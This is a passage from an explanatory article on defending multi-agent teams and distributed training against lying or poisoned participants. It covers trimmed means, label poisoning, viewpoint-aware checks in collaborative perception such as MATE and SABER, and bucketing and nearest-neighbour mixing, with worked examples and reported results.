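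1. For a, the false 5 is the highest value. Trimming removes it along with the lowest honest value, agent 1's. Agents 2 and 3 remain, and they pull the estimate towards 2.5 in state 0 and −1.5 in state 1.
2. For b, the false −10 is the lowest value. Trimming removes it along with the highest honest value, which is agent 3's whenever the team is in state 1. Agents 1 and 2 remain, and they pull the estimate in that state towards −2.5.
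3. The value of b, which matters only in state 1, changes until the estimate there is −2.5. This is 1 below the −1.5 that agents 2 and 3 want, so they keep pushing a upwards whenever the team is in state 1.
4. An equal push downwards in state 0 is needed to balance this, and it occurs when a is 1 above 2.5. The result is a = 3.5 and b = −6.

Trimming each coordinate separately combines one pair of agents' view of a with a different pair's view of b, and no agent's rewards support that combination. The liar's numbers never enter the average, but its message determines which honest numbers the rule discards.

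This is consistent with the proof that a trimmed mean of single numbers stays within the honest range. In every round, the new a lies between values that honest agents sent, but those agents started from the previous round's result, so their messages already contained the earlier error.

The size of the error depends on how much the honest rewards differ. If neighbouring agents' rewards were D apart instead of 1, the same calculation would give an overestimate of 1.5 × D in state 0, so there would be no overestimate if all the agents earned the same reward. Trimming is still better than averaging here, because with the paper's step size of 0.05, a plain average would settle at about 5.0 in state 0 and −4.8 in state 1, close to what the liar sends.

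To address this, Figura and colleagues convert each message into a single number, the estimation error it implies in the current state, and trim those numbers instead. In this example, the estimates then settle at 2.5 and −2.5, both within the honest range. The conversion requires every agent to observe the same state and use the same kind of model, so it does not apply directly to teammates with different views.

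### When averaging beats the robust rules

Averaging can do better than a median if the false values an attacker can introduce are limited. In the earlier example, three honest teammates report 5 m and four report 40 m, so the honest mean is 25 m. An eighth teammate has sound software, but an attacker can fool its sensor, which only reports distances from 0 to 40 m. The average of the eight reports then stays between 21.9 and 26.9 m, at most 3.1 m from the honest mean. The median can reach 40 m, which is 15 m from the honest mean.

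Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, proved a similar result for distributed training. In label poisoning, some machines hold examples with false labels, such as spam marked as legitimate email, but otherwise follow the protocol. The theorems use two distances from the average honest gradient: ξ is the largest for any honest gradient, and A is the largest for any poisoned one. After long training, the squared gradient that remains is at most proportional to

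(f/n)² × A² for averaging, and ρ² × ξ² for a robust rule

where ρ limits how far the rule's result can be from the honest mean, as a multiple of the largest honest deviation. For the trimmed mean, ρ grows in proportion to f/(n − 2f).

When A and ξ are about equal, averaging has the better guarantee. Ignoring constants, the trimmed mean's bound for eight machines is 1.8 times averaging's with one poisoned machine, 4 times with two and 16 times with three. Peng and colleagues also prove that, in this case, no algorithm that treats all machines alike can improve on averaging by more than a constant factor.

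In softmax regression, a standard method of classification, A (the most a poisoned gradient can differ from the honest average) can be similar to ξ (the most an honest gradient can differ from it). The size of an example's gradient has a limit that depends on the example's features and not on its label, so a false label can change the gradient only by a limited amount. If each honest machine holds examples of just one class, the honest gradients already differ from their average by about as much as a poisoned one can.

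The experiments used ten machines, one of which had reversed digit labels. In softmax regression, averaging was clearly less accurate than the robust rules when the machines held similar data. When each machine held data from a single class, averaging was the most accurate, although every rule did worse than averaging did without an attack.

Another test varied how unequal the data were and how many labels the poisoned machine flipped. With the most unequal data, averaging was best at every level of poisoning, including none. Part of its advantage would therefore exist without an attacker, because averaging keeps unusual honest gradients.

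Many teams have no central server, and agents combine only their neighbours' messages. For that setting, *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error of a suitably weighted average depends on the share of poisoned agents in the whole network, while the error of the robust rules depends on the largest share in any honest agent's neighbourhood. In one of the paper's ten-agent networks, a single poisoned agent makes up a tenth of the team but a third of some neighbourhoods. The weighted average was the most accurate method in that network when the agents' data were very unequal, but some robust rules did better when the data were similar.

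The weighted average was also best with very unequal data when the agents formed a line and the poisoned agent separated the honest ones into two groups. That agent still follows the protocol, so it passes on what it learns from each side. A robust rule that discards its messages also loses the honest information in them.

### Attackers who can send anything

These results do not apply to a sender that can transmit any message. A is then unlimited, and so is the error of the average, as in the earlier example of the car that reported 4,000 m.

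The oilfield experiment shows that averaging is not safe against such senders even when honest data differ greatly. Aljumaily and colleagues scored the detector with macro-F1, which gives all 15 classes of traffic equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Plain averaging scored 0.706 without an attack. Its score fell to 0.091 when adversarial sites reversed the sign of their updates, and to 0.046 against attackers who controlled 30% of the sites and adapted to the defence. Against the same adaptive attackers, the paper's own method scored 0.641 and MultiKrum about 0.69, although MultiKrum systematically excluded atypical sites.

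Averaging's good score against mimicry is similarly weak evidence that averaging is safe. Mimicry targets median-type rules, and an attacker who knew the receiver was averaging would send something else, so a fair comparison tests each rule against the attack that harms it most.

Boudou and colleagues compared attackers who poison training data with attackers who send arbitrary messages, under a robust rule that averages the most consistent messages. They measured how much the trained model's loss can change when one honest training example changes, since less sensitive models tend to do better on new data. For convex losses, with f adversarial machines among n, poisoned data add an amount proportional to f/(n − f) to this sensitivity. When a third or more of the machines are adversarial, arbitrary messages add at least an amount proportional to √(f/(n − 2f)). With three adversarial machines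 among nine, these terms are 0.5 and 1 before constants. Below one third, the researchers have no matching lower bound, so the gap is less certain.

A designer therefore needs to ask how an attacker could compromise a teammate. If the attacker can only deceive its sensors or corrupt its training data, the teammate's own software may limit the damage, and averaging is worth testing alongside the robust rules. If the attacker can control what the teammate transmits, the receiver has to impose the limit. This can be simple for distances: if the receiver rejects anything outside 0 to 40 m, two compromised teammates among eight can move the average by at most 10 m. Learned vectors have no natural range, so the designer has to choose a limit, and one that is too tight will again exclude the honest minority.

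## Comparing each message with what its sender should have seen

A distance limit loose enough to accept every honest message also accepts many false ones. However, much of the distance between honest messages is predictable. A receiver that knows where its teammates are and what they can see can work out which differences to expect and count only the rest as disagreement. Researchers have developed this idea mainly for collaborative perception, in which vehicles share what their sensors detect.

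### Taking viewpoint out of the comparison

The method has four steps:

1. Put every report into one coordinate frame. If the aisle is 40 m long and the beam lies 5 m from the robot's end, a teammate at the far end measures 35 m to the beam and one beside the robot measures 5 m, but both are describing the same spot.
2. Estimate which places each sender can see, allowing for obstacles in the way as well as the range of its sensor.
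3. For each place, record whether the sender reports an object, reports free space or cannot see. "I cannot see there" counts as silence and not as a denial.
4. Compare only the senders who can see the same place.

In the six-against-two example, only two teammates can see where the beam lies. The other six report nothing about that spot, so the vote is two to zero in favor of the beam, and the median of the two remaining reports is 5 m. The honest spread, which multiplies κ in the guarantees for robust rules, falls from 230 to zero. If the other six could see the spot and reported it clear, the vote would be six to two against the beam, and the receiver would have good reason to doubt the two.

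These steps add no witnesses. The requirement of 2f + 1 witnesses now applies to the two teammates who can see the spot, not to the eight who send messages.

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) presented an early version for cars, called CAD. Each car uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, to draw a map of the road around it. It divides its surroundings into sectors and marks each sector free as far as the nearest object. It marks the space behind that object, and everything beyond a set distance such as 50 m, as unknown. Two maps conflict only where one car marks a place occupied and another marks it free. The receiver merges the maps and raises an alert if the team's combined detections include an object in free space or omit one from occupied space.

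In simulated scenes with three to five cars, CAD caught 81% to 84% of attacks that invented or hid a particular object. Because the cars took their scans at slightly different times, CAD moved each object forward along its estimated path. Without this correction, the detection rate in tests with invented objects fell from 60% to 35%, at a false-alarm rate below 5%.

### Learning how nearby observations should agree

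Maps of free and occupied space don't help when messages are learned vectors. In *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) had agents learn which differences to expect between such vectors.

Every agent uses the same neural network to encode its observation as a vector, with an uncertainty estimate for each number in it. A Gaussian process, which models how values at different positions vary together, then learns from attack-free data how strongly two agents' vectors should be related, given their relative position. Neighbours with overlapping views should send related vectors, but it isn't suspicious for distant agents to send unrelated ones.

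The receiver considers three explanations for each message:

- **Truth:** the message is related to the others in the way the senders' positions predict.
- **Plausible lie:** the message describes a scene that could exist, but has no connection with the sender's actual surroundings.
- **Implausible lie:** the message could be anything the encoding can express, however unrealistic.

A hypothesis h assigns one of these explanations to every agent in the neighbourhood. The receiver scores each hypothesis by how well it predicts the messages and how likely it was beforehand, and converts the scores into probabilities. The weight it gives to sender i is

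confidence in i = sum of P(h | messages, positions) over every h in which i is truthful

It multiplies each message by this weight, then adds the messages together. If all the weights are close to 1, the result is nearly the same as without a filter. There are 13 hypotheses for six agents with at most one liar, but 577 for eight agents with up to three liars.

Mitchell and colleagues tested the filter with six agents that each saw a small patch of a picture and had to decide whether the whole picture showed a plane or a car. They trained four kinds of adversary. A faulty one has no goal. A naive one learns to mislead without accounting for a filter. A cautious one keeps its messages within the normal range in case there is a filter, and an omniscient one trains against the actual filter. The table shows how often the honest agents were right. Guessing would score 50%.

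| Filter | No adversary | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 74.2% | 50.2% | 54.9% | – |
| Checks each message by itself | 74.5% | 72.7% | 73.3% | – | 54.0% |
| Gaussian process | 76.2% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 63.5% |

The cautious adversary in the last row is the one that trained against the filter in the row above. It reduced accuracy to 54.0% when receivers checked each message by itself, but only to 73.5% when they compared messages, taking the senders' positions into account. Nearly all of the benefit against this adversary therefore came from the comparison.

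The filter protected teams much less against an adversary trained to defeat it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that no filter can reliably catch every liar while leaving honest teams almost unaffected, because a capable liar can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to.

Overestimating the number of liars did little harm. With eight agents and one cautious liar, accuracy was 76.8% when the filter allowed for one liar and 75.1% when it allowed for three. With two liars, accuracy was 74.8% when the filter allowed for two but 57.8% when it allowed for only one. A designer who is unsure of f should therefore set it high for this filter, although a high f can do harm with a trimmed mean.

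In a second task, six agents had to explore a grid as quickly as possible. The table shows how much of the grid they had covered after 58 steps, the fewest a perfect team would need to cover all of it.

| How agents combined messages | No adversary | One naive adversary | One omniscient adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, no filter | 71.9% | 44.5% | – |
| Sum with Gaussian-process filter | 70.4% | 64.9% | 56.5% |
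| Median | 50.9% | 55.9% | – |
| No communication | 45.9% | – | – |

Without an adversary, the median lost 81% of the value of communication (21 of 26 percentage points). The filter lost about 6%, well within the variation between runs. Mitchell and colleagues appear to have put the median into a policy trained with sums, so part of the median's loss may come from not retraining the policy.

The filter works only for teams whose honest members share one encoder, so it cannot compare a camera's message with an air sensor's. Mitchell and colleagues explicitly do not consider mixed teams. The filter also uses two robots' relative position to predict how similar their messages should be. Two robots a metre apart usually see nearly the same things, but a shelf may hide the beam from one of them. The filter could then give a low weight to the robot that sees the beam, because its prediction doesn't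 account for the shelf.

### Updating trust in senders and objects

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) introduces MATE, which does take such obstacles into account. MATE estimates each sender's field of view by ray tracing. The sender projects its lidar points onto the ground and finds the farthest point in each direction. Joining these points outlines the area the sender can see, which ends at walls and parked vans.

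Hallyburton and Pajic found that ray tracing was more accurate than fitting an outline around all the points at once. If the outline is too large, it includes areas the sender can't see, and an honest sender's failure to report an object there is mistaken for a denial that the object exists. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) explains that good estimates are needed to avoid classifying hidden objects as adversarial.

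MATE keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for every sender and every reported object. Each score is the mean of a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α for favourable evidence and β for unfavourable evidence:

trust = α / (α + β)

At each step, the receiver matches each sender's reports to its own list of objects and updates the scores:

1. If a sender reports an object on the list, the object gains favourable evidence in proportion to the sender's trust. The sender gains evidence that is more favourable the more the receiver trusts the object.
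2. If the object is in the sender's field of view but the sender doesn't report it, the object gains unfavourable evidence. The sender's own trust falls if the object is one the receiver trusts.
3. If the object is outside the sender's field of view, neither score changes.

Suppose the beam starts with α = β = 1, a neutral score of 0.5, and all eight teammates have a trust of 0.8. The two who report the beam raise α to 2.6, so its score becomes 2.6 / 3.6 = 0.72. If the receiver wrongly estimated that the other six could also see that spot, then with the same messages and trust values, β would rise to 5.8, the score would fall to 2.6 / 8.4 = 0.31, and the robot would no longer believe the beam is there.

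MATE can also give unfavourable evidence extra weight, so that trust is easier to lose than to gain. When combining reports, the receiver gives less weight to senders it distrusts and flags objects with low scores.

In simulated street crossings where one of four agents invented objects, MATE reduced the tracking error by 94%, to about its level without an attack. When two of the four invented objects, the reduction was 76%. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that liars who coordinate to report the same false object would be much harder to detect, so success against half the team doesn't remove the need for an honest majority.

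### Keeping a separate score for each sender and object

A liar can also protect its reputation under MATE by telling the truth about most things. Suppose a sender reports nine objects correctly in every frame and hides a tenth object. If all the evidence counts equally, 90% of it is favourable, and watching more frames does not change that proportion.

Liu, Wang and colleagues call this problem evidence dilution in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026). Their system, SABER, keeps MATE's general trust scores, but when a sender's reports about a particular object look suspicious, it adds a separate score for those reports. In the example, the score for the liar's reports about the hidden object would be based only on unfavourable evidence.

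The definition of "suspicious" comes from a measurement of honest errors. On OPV2V, a simulated dataset of cars that share sensor data, most false and missing detections were more than 50 m from the car that made them, and most were brief. But an attacker who wants to cause a crash has to falsify detections of something nearby and keep doing so, since a car's tracking software can keep track of an object through a few missed detections.

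SABER therefore considers only objects within a set distance of at least one agent, and tracks repeated contradictions with a running total S. When a sender contradicts the others about an object, by omitting one it declares it can see or reporting one that no other agent supports, S rises by log(p₁/p₀). Otherwise S falls by log((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)), but never below zero. Here p₀ is the rate at which honest senders produce contradictions, and p₁ is a higher rate the designer wants to detect. If p₀ is 5% and p₁ is 50%, each contradiction adds 2.30 and each normal report subtracts 0.64. With a threshold of 9, four contradictions in a row trigger a closer check.

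That closer look works as follows:

1. The receiver estimates the probability q that the object exists, using only the other senders' reports. The sender under assessment has no influence on q, even through its past reports.
2. It scores the sender's consistency v, which is q if the sender reports the object and 1 − q if it omits it.
3. It gives this evidence a weight w = λ × |2q − 1|, where λ is at least 1. The weight is zero if the others' evidence is evenly balanced (q = 0.5), and largest when they strongly support or contradict the object.
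4. It adds w × φ₊(v) to the pair's α and w × φ₋(v) to its β. The functions φ₊ and φ₋ increase the effect of contradictions. It also adds the contradictions it recorded during screening, so the pair doesn't start with a clean record.
5. It takes the lowest of the sender's pair scores and its general score as the sender's overall trust, and flags the sender if this is below a threshold.

Old evidence gradually fades. If the sender's reports about the object consistently agree with the others' again, the receiver stops assessing that pair.

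For example, if the other witnesses make the beam 90% likely, a sender that can see the spot but omits the beam has a consistency of 0.1, and the evidence has weight 0.8λ. If φ₊ and φ₋ count contradiction three times as heavily as agreement, their values are 0.075 and 2.025. With λ = 5 and starting values of α = 8 and β = 2, one omission lowers trust from 0.8 to 0.45, and a second lowers it to 0.32, ignoring fading.

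### How SABER compares with earlier defences

Liu, Wang and colleagues compared SABER with three other defences on 688 attack cases with three to five agents. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), ROBOSAC, a 2023 method, draws random subsets of teammates and compares the results with what the receiver perceives by itself. LUCIA, from 2025, reduces a teammate's influence when its learned features differ from the others' on average.

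The table covers ten-frame attacks on one object. In each cell, the first figure is the share of attackers flagged and the second is the share of honest teammates wrongly flagged. Cars shared either lists of detected objects or learned features. The SOMBRA attack alters a car's whole set of features.

| Attack | SABER | MATE | ROBOSAC | LUCIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object hidden from list | 90.3% / 3.5% | 97.2% / 14.5% | – | – |
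| Object added to list | 100% / 5.6% | 11.4% / 10.1% | – | – |
| Object hidden in features | 85.9% / 1.3% | 94.7% / 26.0% | 3.9% / 3.5% | 30.0% / 27.7% |
| Object added in features | 87.6% / 1.4% | 34.3% / 20.7% | 1.9% / 1.9% | 27.1% / 27.4% |
| Object hidden by SOMBRA | 85.9% / 1.6% | 97.1% / 26.7% | 4.8% / 3.7% | 90.9% / 3.3% |

ROBOSAC missed almost everything because it evaluates a teammate's detections as a whole, and one wrong object barely changes the overall agreement. LUCIA did well only against SOMBRA, whose changes are spread widely enough to affect an average.

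MATE caught more hidden objects than SABER, but it flagged many more honest teammates. Even before the attack began, it flagged 22% to 28% of them, compared with at most 1.5% for SABER. These figures depend on where Liu, Wang and colleagues set the thresholds. A threshold-independent measure is the probability that a randomly chosen honest teammate has a higher trust score than a randomly chosen attacker. For objects hidden from lists, this probability was 94% for MATE and 98% for SABER, so a better threshold might remove much of MATE's disadvantage. For objects added to lists, it was 53% for MATE, close to the 50% expected by chance, and 96% for SABER.

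MATE does badly with added objects partly because a liar's own reports help to establish that the object exists. When Liu, Wang and colleagues let senders influence their own reference in SABER, it stopped flagging attackers who added objects and flagged only 5.5% of those who hid them. Raising the threshold could restore detection, but with more false alarms than the full system. Making MATE penalise contradictions four times as heavily did not solve the problem either, because it then flagged 36% of attackers who added objects and 32% of honest teammates.

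SABER needs time to detect a lie. When attackers added an object to a list, it flagged 1% of them after five frames, 27% after seven and all of them after ten. The dataset has ten frames a second, so a car travelling at 15 m/s would cover about 15 m before SABER reliably flagged the attacker. An attacker that keeps switching targets can also spread its contradictions over many pairs, and Liu, Wang and colleagues do not guarantee that SABER would catch it.

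The low false-positive rates are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how often honest teammates in the minority would be wrongly flagged. Liu, Wang and colleagues chose false objects that at least two honest agents could see throughout the attack, so honest witnesses outnumbered the liar. They also report errors as a share of all honest teammates, few of whom may have been the only one to see something important. To measure the risk to those few, a designer would have to count false alarms separately for teammates who correctly report an object that others miss.

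The risk could be considerable, because SABER uses a sender's lowest pair score. Suppose two robots wrongly declare that they can see the floor behind a shelf, and a third correctly reports a beam there. The third robot appears to contradict the other two in every frame, and its correct reports about other objects cannot offset this. Screening for persistence protects honest senders from brief errors, but not from a field-of-view estimate that stays wrong.

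### Senders who misstate what they can see

A liar can also exploit the rule that silence doesn't count as denial. If one of the two witnesses to the beam claims that it can't see that spot, the vote becomes one to nil and the liar risks no penalty. Or two of the six teammates who can't see the spot could claim that they can and report clear floor, which would turn a vote of two to nil into a tie.

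Liu, Wang and colleagues exclude the first case, arguing that a sender who falsely claims not to see an object withholds information rather than supplying a false observation. Their attackers may lie about visibility in other ways, and the receiver accepts every declaration, but the experiments did not test such lies because they used the same declarations with and without an attack. Hallyburton and Pajic do not test false fields of view either. They expect these to cause disagreements that would lower trust in the liar. This seems more likely when a sender falsely claims to see something than when it falsely claims not to.

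CAD addresses the problem more directly. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* considers attackers who falsify their maps to avoid conflicts. CAD still detects them by comparing honest cars' maps with the team's final detections. If attackers create conflicts everywhere to make the merged map useless, the receiver can fall back on its own map. Alone, that map found 70% to 78% of anomalies in tests with added objects, but only 24% to 29% in tests with hidden objects.

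Shared maps also reveal to attackers which places nobody else can check. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, showed that an attacker who exploits this information can reduce CAD's success against added objects from 83.5% to 32.0%.

A receiver with a map of the shelves could calculate each teammate's view instead of accepting the one the teammate declares, but it would still need to know where the teammate is. Mitchell and colleagues assume that receivers know their neighbours' relative positions, so their filter doesn't cover senders who lie about their positions.

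### Position errors and small lies

Honest senders may not know their exact position or heading. A heading error of one degree shifts the reported position of an object 40 m away sideways by 0.7 m, enough to make one teammate's beam appear in another's free space. MATE's model assumes that senders' positions are known and correct. SABER places all reports in a common coordinate system in its tests and does not study errors in that system.

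When CAD was tested with random errors of up to 0.2 m in position and 0.2 degrees in heading, detection fell by only 3.1 percentage points and false alarms rose by 0.2. However, *V2VLoc* (2025) found that random noise is a poor model of real positioning errors, which are structured and depend on the surroundings. Several cars that misjudge their positions on the same street may therefore cause more persistent conflicts than this test suggests.

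Distance adds another difficulty. In *HEROIC* (2026), which studies teams of different robots, the chance of detecting an object depends on how many pixels it covers:

pixels = focal length × visible height / distance

With a focal length of 600 pixels, a beam 0.3 m high covers 36 pixels at 5 m but fewer than five at 40 m. A distant teammate may have a clear line of sight and still fail to detect the beam, so the receiver should treat its failure to report the beam as missing information. When robots in *HEROIC* did detect something more than 10 m away, the median error in its estimated position was 10 to 18 m. The estimated direction was much more reliable, and a line along it passed within 1 to 2 m of the object. Distant reports are therefore safer to compare by direction than by position.

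A receiver can tolerate these errors by ignoring small conflicts, but this also lets small lies through. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, found that repeatedly shifting a real car's apparent position by about half a metre could cause needless braking, and that existing defences detected fewer than 13% of such attacks. Their defence, which looks for anomalies only around the objects that matter most for driving, detected 58% to 84% with a false-positive rate of 5%. Any distance threshold involves the same trade-off between tolerating errors and catching lies, but here the margin is about the size of positioning errors instead of the 35 m between two honest views of the aisle.

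### Objects with one witness

If only one teammate can see a place, there is nothing to compare its report with. CAD can detect a false object only if at least one honest car observes the same place. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that MATE cannot judge an object from a single agent's reports, and Liu, Wang and colleagues say the same of objects that no honest teammate can check.

One honest robot may not be enough to expose a liar, even when both claim to see the same place. Suppose the honest robot reports the beam and the liar reports clear floor. SABER checks each report against the other, so if both senders have the same general trust, the receiver cannot tell which is lying.

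In the simulated traffic scenes used to test CAD, honest cars' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 m of the receiver and 95.6% within 30 m. These figures count a place as covered if at least one honest car could see it. To tolerate one lying car, a designer needs to know how much of the area at least three cars could see.

The receiver's own sensors can settle some of these disputes. CAD, ROBOSAC, LUCIA and SABER all rely in some way on the receiver being trustworthy, but *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) proposes a defence for when no vehicle can be trusted in advance. The defence repeatedly tests random groups of vehicles and uses the results to estimate how many are malicious and which ones. It may be simpler for the robot in the aisle to slow down after a single report of a beam and drive forward until it can see the spot itself.

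## Mixing messages before taking the median

A receiver has to know what each teammate can see to compare their reports place by place. In distributed training, messages are gradients, which have no field of view, so researchers there use another way to keep a median from discarding unusual honest messages. They first average the messages in groups, then take the median of those averages, which differ less from one another than the original messages did.

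### Averaging in random groups

Karimireddy and colleagues call their version bucketing. Given n messages and a group size s, the receiver does the following each time it combines messages:

1. It shuffles the messages into a random order.
2. It divides them into groups of s. The last group may be smaller.
3. It averages the messages in each group.
4. It applies the median, or another robust rule, to the averages.

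A lemma in the paper describes both the benefit and the drawback of mixing. If the expected squared distance between any two honest messages is at most ρ², then the expected squared distance between the averages of two groups without liars is at most ρ²/s. Each of these averages also equals the honest mean in expectation, because an unusual honest message is as likely to enter a group as any other. But a single liar can spoil a whole group, so if every liar lands in a different group, the share of spoiled averages is up to s times the share of liars among the senders.

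Take the aisle again, with six honest reports of 40 m and two of 5 m. With s = 2, the receiver forms four random pairs, and there are two possible outcomes:

- With probability 6/7, the two 5s fall in different pairs. The averages are 22.5, 22.5, 40 and 40 m, and their median is 31.25 m, exactly the true mean.
- With probability 1/7, the two 5s share a pair. The averages are 5, 40, 40 and 40 m, and the median is still 40 m.

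Over all possible pairings, the average squared difference between two values falls from 525 to 262.5, which matches the factor of two in the lemma.

Now suppose that the two unusual senders are liars who report 4,000 m. With probability 6/7, the averages are 2,020, 2,020, 40 and 40 m, and the median is 1,030 m. Without pairing, the median would have been 40 m. Pairing lets two senders move the result whether they are witnesses or liars, so a team of eight can rely on it against one liar but not two.

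The group size s must be less than n/(2f) to keep the spoiled averages in the minority, so large groups are possible only when liars are rare. With 1,000 senders and ten liars, groups of 40 give 25 averages, of which at most ten are spoiled. The limit on the squared distance between honest values then falls by a factor of 40. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that with suitably large groups, the expected squared error of the geometric median shrinks in proportion to the share of liars. Their bound for the coordinate-wise median has the same form but also grows with the number of coordinates. A plain median has no such guarantee, because its κ never falls below one third.

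### What pairing achieved in training

Karimireddy and colleagues repeated their two digit-recognition experiments with s = 2. The table shows test accuracy when workers held dissimilar data, first with no attackers and then with five of the 25 workers attacking by copying an honest one.

| Rule | No attackers, plain | No attackers, pairs | Mimicry, plain | Mimicry, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.75% | 98.74% | 92.73% | 92.67% |
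| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.75% | 91.53% | 92.56% |
| Geometric median | 82.60% | 97.34% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36% | 95.59% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
| Krum | 89.90% | 93.27% | 37.33% | 53.15% |

Without attackers, pairing recovered about 15 of the 18 points that the coordinate-wise median had lost. The four most common digits made up about 94% of the test, so a score of 95.59% means the network had learned to recognise at least some examples of a fifth. It could still have failed on most of the five rarest digits, because together they made up only about 3% of the test.

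Under mimicry, mixing improved the coordinate-wise median by 14 points, but it remained 14 points behind averaging. Pairing the 25 workers produces 13 groups, and the five copies can fall in five different groups, so the attackers can affect 38% of the values that reach the median, compared with 20% before pairing. Centred clipping had little to gain from mixing because it already performed well in both experiments.

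Krum returns one of its inputs, so the researchers could also count how often each worker's message contributed to the result. In a test with 20 workers, some of whom trained on false labels, plain Krum almost always selected a message from an attacker. With groups of two or three, the selections spread more evenly over the team.

Larger groups are not always worth the added risk. In a test of centred clipping with 53 workers, larger groups made training faster, but pairs were good enough and still worked when nearly a quarter of the workers were adversarial.

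### Averaging each message with its nearest neighbours

*Fixing by Mixing* replaces the random groups with a fixed procedure called nearest-neighbour mixing. For each message xᵢ, the receiver finds the n − f messages closest to it, counting xᵢ itself, and computes

yᵢ = (sum of those n − f messages) / (n − f)

It then applies the median or another robust rule to y₁, …, yₙ. The median still takes n values, but each is now an average of the messages from more than half of the team.

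This keeps extreme lies from distorting the honest teammates' averages. If six honest teammates report 40 m and two liars report 4,000 m (f = 2), the six messages nearest to any honest report are the six honest ones. Each honest teammate's average therefore stays at 40 m, and so does the median.

The table shows what happens to the honest reports of the beam when only the number of liars the receiver allows for varies. All eight teammates are honest in every case.

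| f | Messages in each average | Average for a teammate reporting 40 m | Average for a teammate reporting 5 m | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 31.25 m | 31.25 m | 31.25 m |
| 1 | 7 | 35 m | 30 m | 35 m |
| 2 | 6 | 40 m | 28.33 m | 40 m |

The average for a teammate who reports 40 m includes the six 40s first, which leaves room for only 2 − f of the 5s. More generally, if m honest witnesses agree with one another and everyone else agrees on a different value, each majority average includes only m − f of the witnesses' reports. An honest minority of two therefore has less influence when the rule allows for more liars, and none when f = 2.

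Mixing still makes the messages more alike when f = 2. Their spread falls from 230 to 26, but only because the two witnesses' values move towards the majority's values, which don't change.

The receiver pays for a high f even if nobody lies. Suppose that it mixes for f liars but only a are present, and that the rule it applies afterwards has coefficient κ against a liars. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves that the combination has a coefficient of at most

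12f(κ + 1) / (n − a)

When a = 0, this limit is zero if f is zero and rises with each additional liar the designer assumes, just as the error in the table does.

### Random groups or nearest neighbours

*Fixing by Mixing* criticises bucketing for relying on a lucky shuffle. The lemma holds on average over all shuffles, but for any particular shuffle, some sets of messages end up no more alike than before, even if every sender is honest. In the aisle example, the unlucky pairing gives averages of 5, 40, 40 and 40 m, which have a spread of 230, the same as the original eight reports. A team that reshuffled at every step would draw this pairing about once in seven steps, and the paper argues that such steps give attackers their best chance to do damage.

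In the aisle, however, random pairing is not obviously worse than nearest-neighbour mixing. With f = 1 and no liars, nearest-neighbour mixing is always 3.75 m above the true mean. Pairing is exactly right six times in seven and 8.75 m too high otherwise. Its mean squared error is 10.9, against 14.1 for nearest-neighbour mixing, but its worst error is more than twice as large. A long training run may recover from an occasional bad step, but a robot that decides only once must act on whichever pairing it draws.

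The main theoretical result in favour of nearest-neighbour mixing is that it changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most

κ′ = 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1)

As long as κ stays bounded, κ′ shrinks with the share of liars. The squared gradient that remains after long training is then at most a constant times (f/n) × G², where G² limits the honest spread. Up to a constant factor, this matches the lower bound that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for all algorithms, so the paper calls the method optimal. Bucketing had matched the bound only on average over its shuffles.

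The constant matters for small teams. With 1,001 senders and one liar, mixing lowers the proved coefficient for the median from 4.0 to 0.04. With eight senders, mixing raises it from 5.4 to 7.4 for one liar and from 9 to 27 for two. For large teams, the formulas imply that mixing improves the median's guarantee only when liars make up less than about 9% of the senders. The coefficients are upper limits, so mixing may still help a team of eight in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

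The paper also tested both methods on handwritten digits. Four of the 17 workers were adversarial, and the honest workers' data were extremely unequal. The researchers ran five attacks against each rule and recorded the best accuracy each training run reached. The table shows the average of these accuracies for whichever attack did the most harm. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.03%.

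| Rule | Plain | After bucketing | After nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19% | 36.10% | 70.07% |
| Geometric median | 57.86% | 39.83% | 75.27% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48% | 42.80% | 75.20% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45% | 42.80% | 79.04% |

Nearest-neighbour mixing gave every rule its best worst-case result, including the trimmed mean, whose proved coefficient was already good without it. However, the plain geometric median did better against "A Little Is Enough" (92.01%, compared with 81.26% after nearest-neighbour mixing), and bucketing did better against three other attacks.

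Bucketing made the geometric median's worst case 18 points worse. The group size in this test appears to have been two, which gives nine averages. Four liars, 24% of the workers, can then spoil four of the averages, or 44%. A group size of two would also explain why the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean have identical results after bucketing, because trimming four of nine averages from each end leaves only the middle one, which is the median.

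All these accuracies are somewhat optimistic because they were measured at the best point in each run. Someone training under attack would need trustworthy test data to identify that point.

On CIFAR-10, a harder set of images, two attackers among 17 workers kept the accuracy of the coordinate-wise median with bucketing at about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, even when the workers' data were only slightly unequal. With nearest-neighbour mixing, the result of each step was consistently closer to the honest average and fluctuated less.

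### When many senders lie

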